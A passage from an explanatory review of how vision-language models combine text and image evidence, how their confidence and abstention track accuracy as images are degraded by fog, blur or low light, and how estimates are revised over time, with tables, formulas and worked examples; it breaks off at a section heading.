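If a question has no prior preference, the text alone might favour "grey" with e_T = 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, and the image alone might favour "blue" with e_V = −2, or about 7 to 1. With both weights at 1, the total is 1, and the model prefers "grey". If β_T drops to 0.6, the total is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the model slightly prefers "blue". If blur then weakens the image's evidence to −0.5, the total becomes 1.3, and the model prefers "grey" again, although neither weight has changed since the previous step.

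Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted preferences on new questions in the 25 conditions in which both sources were degraded. The table compares their rule with four others using R², the share of the variation in preferences that each rule predicts.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
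| Follow whichever source gives the stronger preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with both weights at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, plus an interaction between the sources | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, plus a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

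The models evidently blend the two sources, because a rule that follows only the stronger one does much worse. Fitted weights also do clearly better than weights of 1. Letting one source's influence depend on the other adds almost nothing, which is surprising because these networks can mix text and image information at any layer.

The weights carried over to other kinds of degradation. In a second grid, the researchers blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the text so that it gave less and less support while remaining fluent. In one example, the first version of the text described the brand name "Rossignol" as clearly visible on a pair of skis, and the last version mentioned no brand. The original weights predicted preferences on this grid almost as well as newly fitted ones; R² differed by at most 0.021.

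### Strong evidence or a biased weight

A model that usually chooses the text's answer might give text too much weight, or the text might provide stronger evidence. Deng and colleagues called this behaviour "blind faith in text" in 2025. Barua and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations because they measured evidence and weights independently.

On undamaged inputs, the average evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the image, for every model and every set of questions. A text can state the answer outright, whereas a model has to work it out from an image. Gemma3 often followed the text even though its weights were nearly equal or only modestly favoured text. Qwen3.5 gave more weight to images, but its choices still depended on the questions:

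| Questions about | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Overall pull of text ÷ image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Street scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Qwen3.5 leaned slightly towards the image for documents and strongly towards the text for street scenes, although its weights favoured images in both cases. Counting how often a model follows each source would therefore be a misleading measure of its bias.

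The scores only approximate what the models would answer in use. When the researchers let the models reason and then pick from two options, the choice matched the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of cases, and in 82% to 94% where the preference was strong. These figures exclude the 20% to 25% of cases in which a model changed its answer when the researchers swapped the option letters.

### An image that contradicts expectation

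In the five-legged dog pictures, the image conflicted with what the model had learned to expect, and there was no text to consult. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) examined what decides such conflicts in eleven open models. Most of its results come from a set of odd pictures called WHOOPS. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, and the model must complete a sentence about what is on the shoulder. The researchers kept only the items for which the model gave the usual answer, such as "parrot", when it had no picture. With the undamaged picture, the models gave the answer shown in the image, such as "eagle", for 64% to 82% of items.

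The researchers measured the strength of the prior, π, by how strongly the model preferred the usual answer without the picture. They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the formula

log-odds of giving the image's answer = a log τ − b π + c

For a blur of radius σ, the clarity τ is 1/(1 + σ²). In LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, a is 0.31. A blur radius of 8 pixels therefore changes the log-odds of giving the image's answer by 0.31 × log(1/65), or about −1.3, which lowers a 73% chance to about 43%.

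Blur and noise made the usual answer more likely, as did a stronger prior, and both effects were in the sensible direction. The evidence was clear for ten of the eleven models, but the effect of the prior was uncertain in Gemma-3. As in the study of conflicting texts, the two effects were additive, and including an interaction term did not improve the predictions.

Newer models gave the image's answer more often, but clarity affected them in the same way. The figures below are for November 2026 and exclude replies that matched neither answer.

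| Model | Undamaged picture | Strongest blur | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 76% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95% | 91% | 92% |

The prior had a reliably positive effect only for GPT-6.1 Sol. Vankadaru and DuTell had to use the open models' priors in place of the closed models' priors, so this part of the comparison is weak.

### The part of the image that matters

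A single measure of clarity for a whole picture doesn't show where the evidence is, so Vankadaru and DuTell edited the contradicting object separately. Blurring only that object, such as the eagle, moved every open model towards the usual answer. Turning it grey did too, but turning an equally large area elsewhere grey had almost no effect.

The reverse edit gave an even clearer result. Starting from a heavily blurred picture, the researchers restored only the object, which typically covered about a tenth of the pixels. The share of image-based answers rose by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models they tested. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed that share by −2 to 6 points.

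When an object was already clear, sharpening it or raising its contrast did not reliably increase image-based answers in any of the nine models, and cropping the picture to the object reduced them in eight. Cropping corrected some wrong answers but made more right answers wrong, perhaps because the surroundings help a model work out what the sentence refers to.

The researchers also traced the object's evidence inside the networks. They ran a model on the original picture and replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grey copy, one group of layers at a time. This showed that, at a depth of 53% to 74% of the network, the evidence moves from the positions that represent the image to the position that produces the answer. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions, then carry it into the answer.

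Disabling the 20 most important attention heads reversed 4% to 25% of image-based answers in seven of the eight designs, more than disabling random heads did. Amplifying them corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had followed its prior. On another set of pictures, the same amplification made too many correct answers wrong. The evidence followed the same path through the models when the picture and the prior agreed, so the models do not seem to have a separate conflict-handling mechanism that engineers could adjust.

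### When resizing removes the blur

Some models shrink every picture to a fixed size before processing it, which can remove most of the blur that an evaluator has added. If a picture is 1,500 pixels wide and has a blur of 5 pixels, shrinking it to a width of 336 pixels reduces the blur to about 1 pixel, so the model receives a nearly sharp picture.

When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, clarity seemed to have almost no effect in three models with inputs of 224 or 336 pixels. The values of a were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01. When they resized the pictures before blurring them, the values rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. An evaluator who did not know about the resizing would have concluded that image quality did not affect these models.

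### Why one formula predicts much better than the other

Barua and colleagues' rule predicts 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences. Vankadaru and DuTell's two terms explain only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes. Their formula correctly ranks a randomly chosen image-based answer above a randomly chosen prior-based one 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

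The main reason is that the studies measure the image differently. Vankadaru and DuTell use the nominal blur level, which is the same for every picture blurred by that amount. But a blur of 8 pixels can erase a small ring on a finger and leave an eagle easy to recognise. Barua and colleagues measure how strongly each image, at each level of blur, moves the model towards an answer, so their measurement reflects the size of the object, how well the model recognises it, and any blur that resizing has removed.

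Part of the gap arises because a preference score can take any value, whereas Vankadaru and DuTell predict which of two answers the model gives, which is harder when many of the choices are close. When they also analysed the strength of the preference on a continuous scale, the prior explained 9% to 29% of the variance and blur and noise added at most 5 points, which is better but still far below 69%.

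Measurements inside the models support the same explanation. Vankadaru and DuTell compared the scores each model gave to the two answers for each picture about five-eighths of the way through the network. In eight of twelve models, adding this comparison to the prior made the ranking of answers 18 to 26 percentage points more accurate. The comparison is not a pure measure of clarity, however, because the model may already have started settling on an answer by that point.

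Barua and colleagues' method would not solve this problem. They can measure an image's evidence without the text and then predict what happens when the text is present. Researchers cannot remove a model's prior in the same way, so showing the picture alone already produces the conflict that the formula is supposed to predict. They would need an independent measure of clarity, such as how often people recognise the object in the same blurred picture.

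The weaker formula may still be closer to what an engineer needs. Someone who knows only how thick the fog is can use a nominal level to predict a general tendency, but not the output for a particular image.

### Revision prompted by words

New information can also come as a sentence about the scene. In *Defeasible Visual Entailment*, Zhang, Jing and Gogate (2025) tested whether models understand how such a sentence should change a conclusion. Each item has a photograph, a hypothesis that the photograph neither confirms nor rules out, and an update sentence. In one photograph, a brown dog runs through a grassy field, and the hypothesis is that it is chasing a rabbit. The update "The dog is a hunting dog" makes this more likely, while "The ball bounces once" makes it less likely, because the dog may be chasing the ball.

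The researchers built the test from an existing collection in which people had written updates for photo captions, and replaced the captions with the photographs. The 1,972 test items contain equal numbers of strengthening and weakening updates. GPT-4o classified 82% of them correctly, and LLaVA-1.5 classified 52%, about the same as guessing. Three older models that the researchers trained on the task scored 68% to 71%. All of these models are old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

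Writing updates was harder, especially updates meant to weaken a hypothesis. A trained program scored how strongly each update supported the hypothesis, with negative scores for updates that weakened it. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings of GPT-4o's updates. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 when asked to strengthen a hypothesis and −2.5 when asked to weaken one, compared with 5.1 and −4.5 for people. LLaVA-1.5's attempts to weaken a hypothesis averaged 0.5, so on balance they slightly supported it. Models often just described the picture. The program learned from human-written updates, which may have given human writers an advantage.

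A model can recognise that a sentence weakens a hypothesis without revising its own answer. To test revision, an evaluator could record the model's confidence in the hypothesis before and after the update and require it to move in the right direction. Because the dataset labels updates only as strengthening or weakening, the evaluator could also include sentences that only cast doubt on the picture as evidence, such as "The photograph is a staged advertisement". CounterCount's warning that some pictures were altered was broadly this kind of update, and it helped only slightly.

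### Why orderly weighting is not yet correct weighting

Barua and colleagues say they do not claim the models are rational. Their weights describe what the models do, and a system could follow the formula perfectly with badly wrong weights. Even a weight below 1 is hard to judge. Qwen3.5's low weight on text may be a sensible correction, if the model is overconfident when it has only a text, or the model may be neglecting good evidence. The data cannot distinguish these possibilities because neither answer to the questions was correct.

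Clarity doesn't make a source trustworthy. Scrambled words and blurred pixels make a source harder to read, but a fluent text can be false. If a source picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time, its report justifies odds of only 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, however clearly it is written. That is a log-odds of 1.4. If a model treats the report as evidence with a log-odds of 3, the correct weight is 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.46. For a source that is right 95% of the time, the correct weight is nearly 1, even if the text is identical.

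How much a model should rely on a prior also depends on where the pictures come from. Every picture that Vankadaru and DuTell counted as a conflict contradicts the usual answer, so following the prior is always a mistake in their test. In an ordinary picture of a pirate, a blurred bird on the shoulder is probably a parrot. A model that answered "eagle" whenever the outline was slightly ambiguous would do well on the test but badly on ordinary pictures.

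To test whether a system weighs sources correctly, an evaluator needs true answers and sources of known reliability. BayesBench has true answers, so it could reveal that GPT-5 Mini gave an almost worthless image too much influence. For conflicts between text and image, the evaluator could show a model a series of reports with feedback, making one source right 80% of the time and the other 95%, and then swap the two rates without changing how clear or convincing either source looks. A system that weighs sources correctly should gradually come to rely more on the source that is now more accurate.

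## Whether confidence falls when conditions worsen

When fog hides an object and the system has no caption or radar return to rely on instead, it cannot compensate by weighing its sources differently. It should become less confident and eventually decline to answer. To test this, an evaluator makes the conditions worse step by step and checks whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

### Three measurements of doubt

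A VLM writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer options are lettered and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.7, its internal confidence in B is 0.7. Its stated confidence is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. It abstains when it declines to answer, for example by picking an option that reads "I cannot tell".

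Internal confidence, stated confidence and abstention can disagree, because a model writes "90" after an answer in a separate step from choosing the answer. Measuring internal confidence requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide, while anyone can ask for a stated confidence. Abstention needs no threshold, so a person or another program can act on it directly.

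### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance.

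Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| System | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its 20 wrong answers from the right ones. System B's answers all fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.982 and accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is about 0.18. However, flagging System B's answers with confidence below 0.97 would catch every error.

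Real models can behave much like System A. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured stated and internal confidence on the same answers from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. Internal confidence had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a higher AUROC, 0.95.

### What happens to calibration under distribution shift

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides a network's output scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence and a T below 1 raises it, without changing its top answer. Engineers choose T using examples the network did not train on.

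Calibration is normally measured on examples from the same source as the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether good calibration survives when the data change. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and then applied 16 kinds of distortion to the test pictures at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell but confidence did not fall enough to match, and calibration got worse with every method they tried.

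Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures, but its ECE rose steeply as distortion increased. The best method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help with medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. A likely reason is that the networks disagree more about strange pictures, which lowers the average confidence.

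Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest classifier designs were among the best calibrated and that their calibration worsened less under shift. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recent models tend to be underconfident on familiar images, and their ECE can fall when the images change.

A model's calibration can improve by coincidence when images are distorted. Suppose a model has 70% confidence and 85% accuracy on ordinary pictures. If distortion cuts its accuracy to 70% and its confidence stays at 70%, its calibration becomes perfect even though its confidence hasn't responded to the distortion. An evaluator therefore needs to report confidence and accuracy separately at each level of distortion, as well as the gap between them.

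The older remedies still have the same weakness. In tests of satellite-image models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on clear images and applied it under heavy cloud, where expected calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members.

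### Fog measured in metres

Most of these tests grade distortion on a scale from 1 to 5, which has no physical meaning. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used visibility in metres instead. They added fog to 1,000 photographs with the standard equation for light passing through haze:

I = J × t + B × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βz)

Here J is the colour of an object in clear air, B is the brightness of the fog, z is the distance to the object, and I is the colour that reaches the camera. A fraction t of the object's light gets through the fog, and β sets how quickly t shrinks with distance. Visibility, V, is the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. Since e^(−3.912) is about 0.02, V = 3.912/β.

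The typical scene in the study was 13.8 metres deep. At a visibility of 125 metres, the share of light arriving from that distance is e^(−3.912 × 13.8/125), or about 65%. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, it is about 3%.

Fauzan and Surya drew a red box around one object in each foggy picture and asked five small open models what the object was. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. They repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, in two wordings. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-2B.

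| Visibility | Light from 13.8 m | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 125 m | 65% | 98% | 99% | 95% | 4% | 0% |
| 31.3 m | 18% | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 3% | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 0.1% | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
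| 3.9 m | almost none | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | almost none | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

The model still got 74% right when visibility was 15.6 metres, probably because many of the boxed objects were closer than 13.8 metres. At that visibility, about 29% of the light from an object 5 metres away would still get through. By the time visibility fell to 3.9 metres, the model was guessing, but its internal confidence was 80% and its stated confidence was 90%.

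To summarise the lag, Fauzan and Surya find the visibility V_acc at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-air value to chance. They find the same halfway point, V_aware, for confidence. The blind-spot width is

W = log₁₀(V_acc ÷ V_aware)

If accuracy and confidence fall together, W is 0. If confidence holds up until the fog is ten times as thick, W is 1.

V_acc was between 12.1 and 15.9 metres for all five models. In four of them, internal confidence had not fallen to its halfway point even at 1.95 metres, so W has only a lower bound. The smallest of these bounds was 0.79, which means that confidence lagged accuracy by a factor of at least 6.2 in visibility. Thicker fog would hardly have changed this. Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence was 82% even on a plain grey image, so its blind spot may extend to zero visibility.

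The fifth model, SmolVLM2, had a W of only 0.07. Its internal confidence fell from 70% to 38% as its accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, so it was underconfident in clear air and overconfident in fog.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last figure is expected when the picture contains no evidence, because right answers are then lucky guesses and no confidence score can distinguish them from wrong ones. But the model's average confidence should have fallen, and it stayed at 81%.

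### Why the usual fog levels look safe

ImageNet-C, the standard set of distortions, has five levels of fog. Fauzan and Surya matched each level to the physical fog that leaves the same amount of contrast, and found median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. The models failed at visibilities well below these. Qwen3-VL-2B got 97% to 98% right at every ImageNet-C level, so an evaluator who used only this test would conclude that fog hardly affects it.

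The conversion is rough. ImageNet-C adds fog without accounting for distance, so the same level corresponds to very different visibilities in different pictures. The researchers' first measure of contrast also didn't fall steadily as the fog level rose, and they replaced it after seeing the results. But the models' high accuracy at all five levels doesn't depend on the conversion.

The distances in metres are less certain because another model estimated the depth of each scene from the photograph, and nobody checked its scale. If that model doubled every distance, the tested models would actually fail at about 6 to 8 metres. W would stay the same, because it is a ratio of two visibilities. Unlike real fog, the synthetic fog is equally thick everywhere and does not blur anything. The tested models have only 2 to 5 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.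 The researchers also did not test people, whose doubts would be a useful comparison.

### How the wording of the question changes abstention

Four of the models became much more cautious when they could choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". As visibility dropped, their abstentions rose at about the same point as their accuracy fell, or slightly before, with W between −0.21 and −0.06. So fog affected their outputs, even though their confidence scores barely reflected it.

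Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on 53% of questions at 7.8 metres when the option was "I don't know", compared with 85% for the first wording. In a second set of pictures that simulated clear, deep water, it never chose "I don't know" more than 30% of the time. The wording made less difference to the other three models. Naming the cause may help because it prompts the model to judge the image, while "I don't know" could also mean a lack of general knowledge.

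On a subset of the pictures, the researchers told Qwen3-VL-2B to state low confidence if the image was too unclear, but its average stated confidence at 1.95 metres was 96%, higher than without the instruction.

Yes/no questions produced the worst behaviour. When asked whether the boxed object was, say, a bicycle, the models answered "no" almost every time in the thickest fog. The four confident models chose the abstention option for at most 10% of these questions at 7.8 metres, and their internal confidence was between 92% and 100% at 1.95 metres. They wrongly treated a loss of evidence as evidence for "no". The same models had abstained on most of the four-option questions in the same fog, so one question format is not enough to measure how readily a model abstains.

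### Stated against internal confidence

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food, altered to imitate phone-camera problems such as glare, motion blur and low light. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The other model, SmolVLM, almost never produced a confidence number.

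Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence was much more informative than its stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.91 versus 0.69 in severe glare and 0.96 versus 0.57 in severe motion blur. Ferdous also treats the gap on unaltered pictures as statistically reliable, but the model made only one error on those 100 pictures, so the AUROC there shows only where that one answer ranked. The results for glare and blur are better evidence because they are based on 13 and 7 errors.

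In severe low light, accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and internal confidence by only 6. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.650 to 0.756 on the dark pictures. The temperature was fitted on clear pictures, where the model stated about 90% confidence but was right 99% of the time. The fitted value of 0.5 therefore increased confidence, turning 90% into roughly 99%.

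The size of the accuracy drop in low light is uncertain, though. In the follow-up study, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous tested the same model at the same light level and found 60% accuracy. Changes in the prompt or in the scoring of short replies may explain the difference, which the paper does not discuss.

The follow-up also tested the effects of model size and quantization, which saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. The averages below cover all 19 conditions.

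| Qwen2-VL version | Accuracy | AUROC, internal | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Quantization lowered the small model's accuracy by less than 2 points but made its internal confidence much less useful for predicting its errors. Someone who tests the unquantized version and installs the quantized one could therefore be badly misled about when to trust it.

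Stated confidence is sometimes the better signal. In the fog study, the larger Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell from 95% to 61%, while its internal confidence fell only to 84%. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't establish a general rule about model size.

### Confidence as agreement between repeated answers

Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies, and see how often the answers agree. This works even for closed models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used it in *MedQ-Deg* to test 40 models on medical images, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three radiologists set two levels of damage for each type of distortion. The first level left the diagnostic features intact, and the second made diagnosis difficult but still possible. A good model should therefore be less confident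 at the second level but still answer.

For a question with K options, let pᵢ be the share of ten runs in which the model chose option i. Confidence is then

C = 1 − H ÷ log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

C is 1 if all ten answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly over the options. The researchers define the calibration shift as the average C minus accuracy. It was positive for every model and grew as the images got worse.

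The growth is the more convincing part of this result, because C is not a probability. A model that picks one of four options 70% of the time and another 30% of the time gets a C of only 0.56, so comparing C with accuracy does not show exactly how overconfident a model is. Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models tended to have larger shifts on badly damaged images, and compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. Some of that pattern is built into the measure, because if two models are equally consistent, the less accurate one must have the larger shift.

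Across all 40 models and both levels of damage, accuracy averaged 58.8%, 3.6 points lower than on the original images. That is a milder drop than the severe collapse the paper describes. Distortions specific to medical scanners lowered accuracy the most, by 5.4 points, and changes in brightness or contrast lowered it the least, by 2.0. For most models, accuracy fell faster between the first and second levels of damage than between the original images and the first level.

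### When the sources contradict each other

Evidence can also become insufficient because the sources conflict, even if each one is clear. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models that accept video, audio and text. Each of their 255 questions starts with all three sources showing the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replaced every combination of sources with material about something else, which gives 2³ = 8 conditions, including the original. They did this with real and computer-generated clips, for 4,080 test items in total.

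People decided whether the evidence in each item supported an answer. The table compares the target abstention rates they set with the abstention rates of three models on the computer-generated clips.

| Sources replaced | Human target | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.0 | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 6% | 18% | 3% |
| Two | 1% | 20% | 44% | 5% |
| Three | 98% | 60% | 81% | 15% |

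By this standard, models abstain too often with two sources replaced and too rarely with three. The second finding is much more secure. When only one source still shows the dog, the other two usually show two different things, so declining to answer seems reasonable. The people who set the targets probably required an answer in that case because the options included the dog's answer but not the others. With three sources replaced, none shows the dog, so that reason for answering no longer applies.

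The models' confidence barely fell when their sources conflicted. With two sources replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its internal confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Models also relied heavily on text. Their accuracy averaged about 80% when the only original source left was the text, and 36% when it was the audio.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning had mixed effects. With two sources replaced, it cut Gemini 2.0's abstentions from 44% to 24%, closer to the human target, but with three replaced, it cut them from 81% to 51%. Al Nazi and colleagues report that reasoning improved abstention for eight of the ten models. But their score averages the distance from the human target over the table's four rows, and abstaining is almost always wrong in three of them, so a model can improve its score just by abstaining less. A model that never abstained would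 score about 25, where 0 is perfect, not far behind Gemini 2.0's 21 without reasoning.

Reasoning also pushed internal confidence to nearly 100% in six of the eight models that provided probabilities. Once a model has written an argument for an answer, the probability it assigns to that answer may mostly reflect the argument rather than the original evidence. All ten models are old, including the closed ones (Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini), so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

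### The cost of abstaining too readily

A system can avoid every error by never answering, and SmolVLM2 nearly did this in the fog study. It chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of the clear pictures, although it got 85% of them right when it had to answer.

A risk–coverage curve shows how many answers a user must give up to reach a given error rate. To plot it, the evaluator ranks a system's answers by confidence and keeps only the most confident ones. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. System B from the earlier example has no risk at 80% coverage, because its 20 wrong answers rank last. System A's confidence is always the same, so its expected risk is 20% at any coverage.

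In use, an engineer has to choose one threshold and keep it when conditions change. Ferdous set thresholds at which the 4-bit models answered 90% of questions about clear pictures, then applied them to severe low light. Combining the reported coverage and accuracy gives these results per 100 pictures:

| Model | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Withheld a right answer | Withheld a wrong answer |
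|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39 | 0 | 41 | 20 |
| 2 billion parameters | 42 | 6 | 17 | 35 |

The larger model made no errors, but it avoided 20 errors by withholding 61 answers, about two-thirds of which were right. That caution is worthwhile only if an error is more than about three times as bad as an abstention, which is easily true of a missed tumour but perhaps not of a misnamed dessert.

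If the penalty is c for an error and a for an abstention, a system with probability p of being right should answer when (1 − p) × c is less than a, which means when p is greater than 1 − a/c. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This rule requires good calibration as well as good ranking. At the 90% threshold, System A would answer none of the 100 questions, while System B would answer all of them, including the 20 it gets wrong, because its confidence never drops below 95%.

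Ferdous suggests checking an image's quality before the model receives it, as do Fauzan and Surya. Such a check would resemble the monitors in some vehicles and would not depend on the model's own confidence. But a check that rates the image as a whole would also block questions about nearby objects, which can remain clear when the background has disappeared. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, rejecting every image would have discarded the 74% of answers that Qwen3-VL-2B got right.

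## Revising an answer as time passes

A system that cannot identify an object in fog may get a clear view of it two seconds later. How the earlier views affect the new answer depends on what the system carries forward. A tracker carries forward a numerical estimate, such as a pedestrian's position, and updates it with each reading. A VLM watching a video carries forward stored context (earlier frames or notes about them), which it processes along with each question. A system with test-time adaptation carries forward changes to its parameters. Each of these systems can keep an old answer too long or give up a good one too easily.

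### One step of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is a standard way to update an estimate. It stores an estimate x and a variance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The simplest version assumes that the quantity stays roughly where it was. Because the pedestrian may have moved a little since the last reading, the filter first adds a variance Q for that movement:

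P⁻ = P + Q

It then combines the old estimate with a new reading z, whose variance is R:

K = P⁻ ÷ (P⁻ + R)

new x = x + K(z − x)

new P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gain, K, is the fraction of the difference between the new reading and the old estimate that the filter adds to that estimate. This is reliability weighting again, with the old estimate as one of the cues.

Suppose the filter estimates that a pedestrian is 12 metres away, with a variance of 1 square metre, and Q is also 1. A radar reading with a variance of 2 then puts the pedestrian at 14 metres. The predicted variance P⁻ is 1 + 1 = 2, so the gain K is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, the new estimate is 13 metres, and the new variance is 1 again. The gain will therefore stay at 0.5 at every later step if Q and the radar variance don't change.

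If the true distance suddenly changes by 4 metres, the average error after n readings is 4(1 − K)ⁿ. While the pedestrian stands still, noise in the readings gives the estimate a variance of KR ÷ (2 − K). The table shows how the engineer's choice of Q affects this error and the variance.

| Assumed movement, Q | Gain, K | Readings until the average error is at most 0.5 m | Jitter (standard deviation) |
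|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 m² | 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 m |
| 1 m² | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 m |
| 16.2 m² | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 m |

With the smallest Q, the filter assumes the world changes slowly, so its estimate is stale for many readings after a sudden change. The largest Q makes the filter react at once, but the jitter in its estimate is then almost as large as the radar's noise of 1.4 metres.

R has to change with the conditions. If fog raises it from 2 to 8, the gain in the example drops to 0.2, and the estimate moves by 0.4 metres instead of 1. A filter that kept the clear-air value would follow the extra noise. If no reading arrives, the filter keeps adding Q to the variance. After eight missed readings, the variance is 9, a standard deviation of 3 metres. A tracker can therefore keep reporting a hidden pedestrian for a while with steadily falling confidence.

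### Shifting a search after a closer look

A VLM usually has no stored variance to update. If it receives a second image in the same conversation, it processes both together, and any revision comes from how the network combines them. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such revisions resemble Bayesian updates when a model searches a very large picture by zooming in on parts of it.

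Let p be the probability that the target is in a region, and φ the probability that a close-up would reveal it if it were there. If the close-up shows nothing, their model implies that the region's probability should become roughly

new p = p(1 − φ) ÷ (1 − pφ)

With p = 0.4 and φ = 0.9, the probability drops from 40% to about 6%. The probabilities of all the other regions rise by the same factor, so 20% becomes about 31%. If the close-up is too blurred to reveal anything, φ is 0 and no probability should change.

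The researchers divided each of 150 remote-sensing pictures, such as satellite images, into nine cells and measured how much probability a vision-language model (VLM) gave to each cell. They then showed the model a sharp close-up of either the target or an irrelevant region and measured the probabilities again. After a close-up of the target, the probability of the target's cells rose close to 1. After an irrelevant close-up, the probability of the cells it covered fell almost to zero, and the probability of the target's cells rose.

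Both shifts are in the right direction. However, part of the target's gain could be automatic, because probabilities must add up to 1 and any probability the viewed cells lose must go to other cells. A stricter test would check whether the unviewed cells keep their relative proportions, as Bayes' rule requires. It would also include blurred close-ups, after which the model should not rule anything out.

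### What a video model keeps

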